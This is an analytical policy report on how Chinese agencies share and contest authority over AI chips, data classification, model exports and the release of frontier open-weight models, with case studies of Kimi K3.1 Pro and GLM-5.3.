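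The next dispute concerned the H200, a much stronger chip that President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell to China. In mid-January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told its agents the chip was not permitted. By the end of the month, Reuters reported that several large AI developers had received approval to buy H200s. Its sources said that MIIT and MOFCOM had given the approvals, while the NDRC was still deciding the conditions.

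Chip purchases are a very clear case of overlap. The CAC could object to a purchase on security grounds, the NDRC could attach conditions to it or to state funding, and customs could hold the shipment. Even a developer with MIIT's approval could not get its chips if they were held at the port. When powers overlap in this way, any one agency can stop a purchase or delay it with little effort, and a company needs all of them to agree to be sure the purchase will go through.

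The conflict is harder to assign to particular agencies because much of it was inside the NDRC. The commission wants better models for its AI+ initiative, and Chinese developers wanted Nvidia's chips to train them. But it also wants a domestic chip industry, and Chinese chipmakers needed those same developers as customers. The conflict also involved several leaders. Asia Society says that Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who oversees industry and state-owned assets, has influence over procurement rules on foreign AI chips in state systems, while the NDRC is in Ding Xuexiang's portfolio.

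The change from refusal at the border to approval within about two weeks could have come from bargaining among these bodies, or from a decision by the top leaders about relations with Washington, which the agencies then carried out. The press reports do not show which explanation is correct.

### Who decides which data are important

Data cases have a more orderly procedure, at least on paper. The Data Security Law of 2021 defines core data as data that concern national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests. A State Council regulation in force since January 2025 defines important data, one level below, as data whose leak, damage or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety.

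Neither the CAC nor MOFCOM decides alone which data fall into these classes. A national coordination mechanism, set up under the Party's top body for national security, oversees a catalogue of important data. Ministries and regions then write detailed lists for their own fields. For example, MIIT covers industrial and telecoms data, and financial and health regulators cover financial and health data. Companies must identify and report the important data they hold, and the responsible department confirms the classification.

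Suppose the sensitive grid data that a power company used to train its 7-billion-parameter model are records of the load on individual substations. If the National Energy Administration, probably the responsible department, classifies those records as important, its decision also affects the other regulators.

To send the records to an engineering firm in Germany, the company needs a security assessment by the CAC. The provincial CAC office checks that the application is complete, and the central CAC normally has 45 working days after accepting it to finish the assessment. The CAC said that by March 2025 it had assessed 44 applications involving important data, of which seven had failed.

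If the company keeps the records in China and wants to send the German firm the trained model, it will need a licence from MOFCOM once the draft export list takes effect. If the energy regulator had classified the records as core data, MOFCOM could not license the model. The energy regulator would in effect have decided whether the model could leave the country, though it may never have seen it. Because the NDRC oversees the National Energy Administration, the planning system would influence export control without signing any export rule.

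The two sets of export rules may not fit together well. Under the CAC's 2024 rules on cross-border data, a company need not apply for an assessment of important data unless a department or region has told it that the data are important or has publicly listed them. MOFCOM may not give model exporters the same protection. A regulator could also classify data as important after a company has trained a model on them, and the company could not easily remove them.

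The remits can also overlap because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. If the power company's model can reproduce substation records, sending it abroad may also send those records abroad. The company might then need both the CAC's assessment and MOFCOM's licence, and no public rule appears to settle whether one could replace the other.

The bodies that classify data also have different incentives. An energy official who leaves a sensitive dataset off the list may take the blame for a leak, while one who lists too much will probably hear only complaints from companies. The National Data Administration, which wants companies to share and use more data, would prefer short lists. But Asia Society reports that companies have strong reasons to protect commercially valuable data and that early attempts to inventory their data met resistance.

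### How agencies settle disputes

Departments reach most agreements before publication, through joint signature. Under the Legislation Law, if a subject falls within the powers of two or more State Council departments, they must either ask the State Council for a regulation or issue a rule together. Each department can refuse to sign until the text suits it. The public sees only the rules on which everyone agreed, so the lack of open disputes in published documents is weak evidence that the departments rarely disagree.

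The law also covers disputes that arise later. If the rules of two departments contradict each other, the State Council decides between them. If two agencies both want to punish the same act and cannot agree, they ask their common superior to choose. This works well for MIIT and MOFCOM, which both answer to the State Council, but less well for the CAC, whose staff are also the office of a Party commission. The first superior that the CAC and MIIT share may in practice be the Party's top leadership, which is unlikely to take up a case as minor as an unlabelled video.

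Party commissions can settle more important disputes because they bring ministers together under a leader who outranks them. But each commission covers only part of AI. Cai Qi, who chairs the cyberspace commission, ranks fifth in the Politburo Standing Committee, and Ding Xuexiang, who chairs the science and technology commission, ranks sixth. A dispute between the CAC and the Ministry of Science and Technology would therefore set two of the country's most powerful men against each other, unless they agreed privately or Xi decided.

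Leaders also settle disputes through written instructions called *pishi*, which seldom become public. A senior leader writes a comment on a report, and the agencies treat the comment as an order, so an agency in a dispute has good reason to get its own report to a leader first. The CAC is well placed to do this. Asia Society expects the CAC's assessments of AI threats to reach the top quickly because Cai oversees the cyberspace system.

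Working groups handle problems that need attention for months or years. Besides the unconfirmed NDRC-led group on AI policy that Sheehan described, Asia Society mentions a reported leading group on the semiconductor industry with its office at the NDRC. This group includes a separate organisation for AI under Huang Ru, an NDRC vice-chair and microelectronics expert. Asia Society also says the NDRC's AI work appears to rely on small task forces with staff borrowed from other ministries and local planning commissions. The two accounts support each other, but neither is based on a published document and both may draw on the same rumours.

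Another solution is a standing joint office, such as the one that reviewed Manus, which the NDRC hosts and leads jointly with MOFCOM. Asia Society thinks MOFCOM may start or manage a sensitive case, but that higher-ranking bodies such as the NDRC can step in. However, the NDRC and MOFCOM have the same formal rank, so any advantage the NDRC has must come from its connections, its wider portfolio or its control of money.

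### The Cybersecurity Law and the planned AI law

The legislature could settle many of these questions by naming one lead regulator, but it has so far avoided doing so. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a new Article 20 on AI. According to Legal 500, the article requires the state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and security supervision, but creates no detailed duties for companies. Because it gives these tasks to "the state", the CAC, MIIT, MOST and the NDRC can each cite it to support what they already do. The CAC benefits a little more than the others because another part of the law makes it the coordinator for cybersecurity.

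A general AI law might go further. The legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500 reports no official draft. The State Council's own legislative plan for 2026 called for faster progress on laws for the healthy development of AI, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The plan also covers separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and other subjects. If officials pass these laws one at a time, they can keep assigning each subject to a different body.

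Scholars have written their own draft AI laws, which have no legal force. The Model Artificial Intelligence Law, from a team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would create a dedicated AI regulator and require licences for high-risk activities. A second draft, by scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law, focuses on risk grading, stricter rules for advanced systems and liability for harm.

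A new regulator would have to take powers, staff and perhaps money from bodies that will all be consulted on the law, so the theory of bargaining predicts a more modest result. One possible model is Article 4 of the CAC's draft on human-like AI, which made the CAC responsible for overall coordination of such services nationwide. An AI law could use the same formula for the whole field and leave every ministry with its existing tasks. The main dispute would then be whether the law names the CAC or the NDRC as coordinator. Legal 500 gives the central coordinating role to the CAC and says only that the NDRC supports AI infrastructure, while Sheehan calls the NDRC "The Coordinator". Both may be right, if the CAC coordinates enforcement and the NDRC coordinates policy.

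### Who speaks for China in talks with the United States

Foreign governments want to know who leads on AI in China because they have to decide whom to invite to talks. At the first official US–China dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese co-chair was Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. Its article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance did not lead these talks.

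President Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Sheehan then thought Vice Premier He Lifeng was the most logical counterpart for the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Sheehan suggested that the NDRC lead the Chinese delegation, with the foreign ministry's arms control department as the likely alternative. He suggested the CAC for any talks on mandatory model testing.

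The first meeting took place in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that He Lifeng led the Chinese side in trade and economic talks that also covered AI, and named no other Chinese participant. Four days later, a MOFCOM spokesperson called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 29 September, Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported an official statement that China was willing to continue exchanges.

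Sheehan was right about He Lifeng, but the choice is weak evidence of who leads on AI at home. He Lifeng was already in charge of trade talks with Bessent, and AI became part of that agenda. He used to run the NDRC, which might give the commission an advantage, but MOFCOM briefed reporters. The CAC, which has done more than any other body to regulate AI, had no visible part in the meeting.

Asia Society warns that MOFCOM and the foreign ministry can take part in such talks but have no authority to align China's military, security, industrial and planning systems. Sheehan similarly sees a problem in that the Chinese officials who are best at dealing with Americans often lack power, while more powerful officials often lack the experience or the wish to do so. If a later meeting turns to tests for frontier models, whether someone from the CAC or its technical bodies attends would be more informative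 than who leads the delegation.

### Rivals or specialists

The division-of-labour reading fits the published rules well. The CAC has led on public AI services since 2021, MOFCOM leads on exports, and MIIT leads on factories. No two bodies are publicly known to have issued binding AI rules that a company could not obey together. Sheehan wrote in 2023 that the CAC's lead might weaken as regulation moved beyond online content, and that MOST might become more prominent. Three years later, the CAC was named first on the guidelines for AI agents, which go well beyond content, and ethics review had passed from MOST to MIIT.

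That stability suggests a milder rivalry, in which agencies defend the fields they already have and compete mainly over new ones, rather than a constant struggle over every subject. Departments competed over who would control a Chinese AI safety institute, and the leadership moved several data tasks from the CAC's Party office to a new agency under the NDRC. In the chip case, at least four bodies became involved in purchases that no AI rule had assigned to any of them.

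Which reading applies therefore depends largely on how old the subject is. A company with a new chatbot can expect the division of labour to hold, because years of CAC rules and more than a thousand filings have settled who is in charge. TC260, MIIT's institutes and the state security ministry are all active on models that can break into computer systems, but none has clear authority over their release. Several of them may ask a company for such a model out of rivalry, or each may wait for another to take responsibility.

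## Who can stop or delay the release of a frontier model

Officials who want to keep a dangerous model away from users could try to forbid its release or delay it by withholding a decision. They could also try to set conditions for release, such as removing some of the model's abilities, or to withdraw the model after people have started using it.

Few published Chinese rules let anyone forbid a release. Once the revised export catalogue takes effect, MOFCOM will be able to refuse a licence to export a restricted model, and exporting a prohibited one will be illegal. The CAC can order a company to suspend a public service, but in its filing procedure companies make corrections and try again, and the CAC publishes no refusals.

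Delay can hurt a developer almost as much as a ban. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). It launched an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 88 days later, on 23 October, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The full export licence procedure can take 63 days, so a model could be close to obsolete by the time its developer got the licence.

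The CAC in effect attaches conditions to a release when it sends a company back to retrain a model or strengthen its filters. It can also withdraw a chatbot, because the provider can switch it off, but no agency can withdraw a model file that thousands of people have copied.

### Seven cases

The table covers the case where a frontier model built in China exceeds one of the size limits in the draft export list, the model has not used sensitive data, and no foreign company is trying to buy its developer.

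| Case | Body | Legal act | When it applies | Question officials ask | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for the Chinese public | CAC | Interim measures on generative AI | Before launch and during operation | Does the service keep out forbidden content? | Withhold the filing number; order a suspension |
| Service for Chinese firms only | CAC, in doubtful cases | The same measures | Before launch, if officials treat the users as the public | Could the service shape opinion or mobilise people? | Require filing |
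| Service for foreign users only | None, if the model stays in China | None; the draft export list exempts online access | Does not apply | None | No stated power |
| First publication of open weights | MOFCOM | Announcement No. 48 now; revised catalogue later | Before the upload | Is the technology on the list? | Now: probably require registration. Later: probably issue an automatic licence |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | MOFCOM, with MOST | The same two acts | Before the transfer | Now: who gets what, and for what use? Later: may this export go ahead? | Now: require registration. Later: refuse a licence |
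| Internal use by the developer | The developer's own ethics committee | Trial measures on AI ethics review | Before and during the project, if it falls within their scope | Are the project's risks acceptable? | Reject, suspend or end the project |
| Weights already published | CAC, for Chinese services built on them | Interim measures | When someone offers such a service | Does that service keep out forbidden content? | Suspend the service, but not recall the copies |

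The second case depends on who counts as "the public". A developer that supplies a model to a bank for use by the bank's analysts probably doesn't need to file. If the bank puts the model into an app for its customers, it will want to use the lighter app registration, which requires the model to have been filed. A developer that hopes to sell widely therefore has a commercial reason to file even when the law does not clearly require it.

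The interim measures exempt tools that never reach the public, so the claim in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, that "unregistered models cannot legally operate in the Chinese market" is too broad. The Lawfare analysis also links registration to government procurement and to vouchers for computing power, so a developer that skips it could lose state customers and subsidies as well as the consumer market.

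A service offered only to foreigners has the weakest controls of the seven. The CAC's measures do not cover it as long as the developer blocks users in mainland China, and MOFCOM has said that access through an API is not an export of the model. By contrast, on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using two models by the American developer Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide, as the independent researcher Collin Hogue-Spears recounts in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*. The controls lasted 18 days. Export law can stop an online service if a government defines access as an export, and Chinese officials could still adopt that definition in the final list or in a later rule.

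A developer will later need a licence, the strictest export check, to install a model on a foreign customer's servers, but in December 2026 it only has to register. The licence will have little effect if the developer has already published the same weights, because the customer can download them.

The filing requirement doesn't clearly cover the first publication of a model's weights. The interim measures govern services that generate content for the public, and a model file generates nothing until someone runs it. Developers usually launch a chatbot at about the same time, which gives the CAC a chance to see the model, but no public rule requires them to withhold the weights until the chatbot has a filing number.

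### Why nobody can recall published weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights has the whole model, and copying is quick. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the German website KIberblick, gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for running GLM-5.3, a model by the Chinese developer Z.ai. A file of that size takes about 29 minutes to download at one gigabit per second. At four bits per parameter, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 would fill 1.4 terabytes and would take a little over three hours to download at the same speed. Officials who learned of a release from the next morning's news would be too late to prevent copying.

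If the CAC ordered Z.ai to remove GLM-5.3 the following day, Z.ai could delete its page on Hugging Face, the American platform where it posts its models. But it could not delete the copies on other people's machines, and some of those people would probably upload the files again elsewhere. An order that named only the original file also would not cover the altered versions that users make. By March 2026, Alibaba's models had more of these on Hugging Face than Google's and Meta's combined, according to Xinhua.

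A licence does not solve the problem either. *GLM-5.3*, the model's page on Hugging Face, lists Z.ai's own licence, so Z.ai can presumably take action against a company that breaks its terms, but the licence is unlikely to deter criminals who run the model in secret.

Foreign governments face the same limit. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026), a newsletter article, contrasts the White House's resistance to wider access to Anthropic's Mythos with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came out in April under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Security testers were soon running the DeepSeek model on their own machines to see if it could find software flaws, and the US government could not take those copies away, whatever it decided about Mythos.

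Penalties after release are therefore a poor substitute for a decision beforehand. A fine or suspension might persuade the next developer to be more careful, but it doesn't reduce the number of copies. An order to withdraw the model could even weaken Chinese security, because law-abiding Chinese companies would stop using it to look for flaws in their own systems while attackers abroad would keep it.

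Border controls have a similar weakness. Officials can allow a physical product to be sold at home and stop shipments at the port. But once a developer posts weights on an open website for Chinese users, people in every country can download them, so any border check has to happen before the domestic release. MOFCOM's registration duty does apply before release, but the announcement doesn't require anyone to test what the model can do. After publication, the exemption for public technology removes the model from MOFCOM's control.

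Some protections do stay with the file. According to Constantin, Moonshot says that it cut hacking data before releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro.

That kind of change is part of the model, whereas a filter on the developer's server protects only people who use that server. But someone with enough computing power can still train a downloaded model on new hacking data.

One can reasonably argue that the danger is smaller than this suggests. *China's Mythos Moment*, an August 2026 episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, discussed whether open weights matter much when an attacker needs a data centre to run a frontier model at scale, and the argument that giving everyone the tools makes systems safer. Hardware requirements keep out casual users but are a weaker obstacle to a criminal group that can rent servers. Computing costs also tend to fall while the model files remain available.

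### Kimi K3.1 Pro, body by body

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most useful release to trace, because Moonshot AI published its weights after MOFCOM's registration duty began on 16 October. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial run. Such training normally leaves the parameter count unchanged, so K3.1 Pro should have about 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the draft list's limit of 2 trillion. It probably also met the test of being among the world's ten most capable models, since the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis had ranked K3 third in July.

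Moonshot opened the model to users through its apps and API on 23 October and promised the full weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face.

| Body | Its possible role | What is documented | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's ethics committee, under rules led by MIIT | Review of the project's risks | Moonshot says it cut hacking data | Whether a committee reviewed the project or asked for the cut |
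| CAC | Filing of the Chinese chatbot | The company offers Kimi as a public service | Whether the new version needed fresh tests |
| MOFCOM and MOST | Registration before export | The duty was in force, and the model appears to fit the draft list | Whether Moonshot registered |
| NDRC | No formal role in a release | A press report that it told Moonshot to refuse American capital without approval | Whether anyone consulted it |
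| Police, state security ministry and CNCERT | Security advice or testing | Nothing specific to this model | Whether any of them tested it |

The MOFCOM entry matters most. The CCTV-affiliated account reported the DeepSeek and MiniMax registrations on 22 October, the day before the launch, but did not name Moonshot. Moonshot may have registered later without publicity, or decided that a free upload was not one of the listed cases. It may also have ignored the duty to register, but that seems less likely because it depends on official goodwill and was considering a stock market listing.

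The state's reaction afterwards was friendly. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) opened with the release on 27 November and called the model the world's largest open-source model. It also quoted a deputy director of the CAC on the growth of AI use. The Party's main newspaper would hardly have celebrated a release that the leadership considered illegal or reckless. However, the article doesn't mention anyone approving the weights beforehand, and its praise doesn't show that anyone did.

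The wait of about twelve days between the service and the weights is weak evidence of an official check, because Moonshot announced the deadline on the first day. Any check would have had to be either already complete or very predictable. Z.ai left a similar gap with GLM-5.3 in August, before the registration duty existed.

The question of danger is better documented in the case of GLM-5.3. Z.ai introduced the model on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, and the company wanted to strengthen its safeguards first. According to KIberblick, Z.ai missed its announced date and then published the weights on 28 August.

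Z.ai's own figures explain the caution. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. On CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, it scored 84.5, slightly above Claude Fable 5. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that a centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks among those it evaluated, and about four months behind the American frontier.

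No Chinese agency is publicly known to have tested GLM-5.3 before Z.ai released the weights, or to have asked for the two-week delay. Officials had met Z.ai only weeks earlier about restricting access to advanced models, so they may have advised the company privately. The published record supports the simpler account that Z.ai found the danger, postponed the release and decided for itself when the model was ready.

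### Informal powers over developers

Formal rules specify which office can stop a company. But any office whose cooperation the company will need later can also pressure it informally, even over activities that no rule covers, including internal use and services for foreigners.

A summons is the most visible way for regulators to intervene. The Data Security Law lets them call in an organisation whose handling of data creates a significant security risk and require it to correct the problem. The CAC publicly summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip in 2025. Officials can also hold less public meetings, such as the July 2026 talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Hogue-Spears attributes those meetings to MOFCOM, while according to the notes to ChinaTalk's podcast, both MOFCOM and the NDRC were considering export controls on model weights. These accounts may all derive from Reuters, so they should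 not be treated as independent confirmation. They also do not show that officials ordered a company to hold back a particular model.

Telephone calls and private advice leave even less evidence. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026) says that developers keep in regular informal contact with regulators. One contributor expects a company with a very dangerous model to seek informal approval before release, for fear of a later crackdown. In the podcast, a speaker called releasing a frontier model without warning the authorities "very bold and self-destructive behavior". These are informed judgements about how companies would behave rather than reports of what officials did.

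In the best-reported case of official advice delaying a model, no agency had to issue an order. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing anonymous sources familiar with the matter, that authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's processors instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek then had persistent technical problems while training its next model and had to postpone it by months. Officials apparently wanted to support a domestic supplier, not to delay the model.

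Travel limits put pressure on the people who develop AI models. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and had asked those who travelled to report their plans. Later that month The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports, reportedly to protect secrets. Together with the reported restrictions on Manus's founders, these accounts make it fairly credible that AI developers face travel limits, although officials have confirmed none of them. There is no public evidence that anyone has used such limits to stop a model's release.

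State shareholders have a more formal position inside a company. In 2021 a state-backed firm linked to the CAC bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director. Small holdings with special rights like this are called "golden shares". A director can ask questions and carry messages that an outside regulator cannot, but has no veto unless the company's rules grant one. Local state funds have also invested in Z.ai. Cities that compete to attract AI companies have little reason to slow their own investments, so these funds may push for an early release as easily as a late one.

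These tools work best on companies that expect to need the state again. They are also imprecise, and a developer may misread a hint, as DiDi seems to have done before its New York listing. That mistake is much harder to repair once a model's weights are online.

### The view that CAC filing is already a release gate

Hogue-Spears argues most directly that China already has what it needs. He starts from the filing system, which officials have run since 2023. Companies know what evidence it requires, and prepared firms can get through it quickly. Baidu, for example, released its Ernie Bot chatbot 16 days after the interim measures took effect.

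He then argues that officials could extend the same procedure from content to capability. They would need new standards for which models require closer review and what evidence developers must submit, but "no new legal theory". The additions could include disclosure of hacking abilities, stricter checks after retraining and limits on who may use the model.

The starting point is sound for chatbots. The extension is also plausible, because officials already apply a vague phrase about public opinion to almost every public chatbot, and they could easily add questions to the form. But the extension would stretch the law's purpose. A coding model that produces no political content can be dangerous without having much power to mobilise people, and provincial offices that know how to check political answers may not know how to test whether a model could help attack a power grid.

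The larger objection is that the filing requirement covers the service but not other ways of using or releasing a model. A developer can still use the model internally, sell access only to foreigners or publish the weights. The foreign market is big enough to matter. People's Daily reported that Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens in one week of November on OpenRouter, an international platform that connects users to many models. Hogue-Spears calls open release the "hardest call", but his main argument works only if officials first tie filing to the publication of weights.

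### The view that nobody owns dangerous capability

No public rule requires an agency to test a model's hacking ability before release. The opposing view is that if no agency has this duty, the developer decides whether to release the model.

Some releases fit this view. ChinaTalk notes that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out without visible scrutiny. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that DeepSeek published the weights of its V3.2 model without documented safety testing. It adds that the government already has the tools to make companies adopt safety policies, so the gap is a matter of choice.

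The Ministry of Commerce's draft weakens the claim that nobody has responsibility, because its entries on cyber tools would give the ministry authority over the export of some hacking capabilities. The controls would still not cover releases that stay within China or foreign use through an API.

Developers have also started to adopt their own safety policies. Ma reports that DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risks around the start of December. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sets stricter requirements for releasing the company's most advanced models. The essay's statement that no leading Chinese company had a safety policy is therefore out of date. Ma writes that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly announced new restrictions too. However, a company can weaken its own policy when a competitor gets ahead, and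 outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether anyone checks the results.

The state security ministry would not announce that it had tested a model, so a lack of visible scrutiny does not prove that there is none. But a developer could not learn from secret testing which agency's approval it needed.

### The view that Party leaders can override the division

A third view is that the formal division of authority matters little, because the CAC and every relevant ministry answer to the Party leadership. Companies also depend on the state for listings, electricity, customers and permission to operate. If the leaders wanted to stop a model, they could tell any of these bodies to call the developer, who would almost certainly obey. The strongest evidence for this view is the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus.

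Leaders may not learn about a dangerous capability in time to stop a release. Someone must notice it, understand it and warn them before the developer uploads the model. One ChinaTalk contributor worries that everyone with the expertise to brief the government also has a stake in the AI race. A developer that expects to profit from a release may understate the risk, while a security agency may exaggerate it to gain control of the model.

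Agreement among the leaders could also take time. An order to hold back a famous open model would please the security services and disappoint officials who want exports, and the two sides answer to different senior leaders. The state could still undo Meta's purchase of Manus after months of discussion because shares can be returned, but the same delay would defeat an attempt to stop an open model's release, since downloaded copies cannot be recalled.

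Formal responsibility matters even where leaders can override it. An agency required to test models would warn leaders of risks, and a rule that made developers wait before releasing them would give leaders time to act.

### If a Chinese model matched Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos is the usual reference point because Anthropic judged it too capable at hacking for general release. According to the newsletter on Mythos and DeepSeek, roughly 50 organisations had early access. The three views lead to different expectations about a Chinese equivalent.

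If developers must file a model with the CAC before release, the CAC would add hacking tests to the filing process. Hogue-Spears expects controlled testing with government agencies and trusted institutions first, then access through monitored APIs, and later a reduced version for consumers. If no agency is responsible, the developer would decide whether to release the model, and new rules would follow a serious incident. If China's leaders decide, they might reserve the model for ministries and state companies, keep it secret or allow its release, depending on how alarmed they are.

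Four ChinaTalk contributors who follow Chinese AI closely assigned odds to similar outcomes in July, using invented scenarios, and their estimates differed. One gave a 65 percent chance to staged access, with the state and large companies getting the model first. Another gave 45 percent each to staged access and a release with little interference. The third thought staged access most likely, at 45 percent, and the fourth thought a secret model most likely, also at 45 percent.

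EconoTimes reports that in Anthropic's own evaluation, GLM-5.3 carried out a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12 percent), compared with 56 (14 percent) for Claude Mythos Preview, the early version. In a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 percent of trials, compared with 6 percent for Mythos Preview. The gap was small in these tests, though they don't show that the models are equal in every kind of hacking. Anyone could already download GLM-5.3.

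The developer was cautious for two weeks before that release and the state made no visible decision, which largely fits the view that nobody is responsible for the problem. MOFCOM proposed its limits on cyber tools seven weeks later. MiniMax's partial release of M4 in December was closer to staged access, apparently by the company's own choice. Several developers tightened their policies at about the same time. Private guidance from officials could explain this, but so could competition and shared worry about the technology.

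Future events could help show which explanation is right. A new standard that added hacking tests to CAC filing would support Hogue-Spears, especially if it also required developers to wait for the results before releasing weights. If a leading laboratory suddenly stopped making public announcements, or a model appeared only inside state companies, that would suggest an order from higher authorities. If another developer releases a model stronger than GLM-5.3 after only its own tests, the release decision will still be the developer's.
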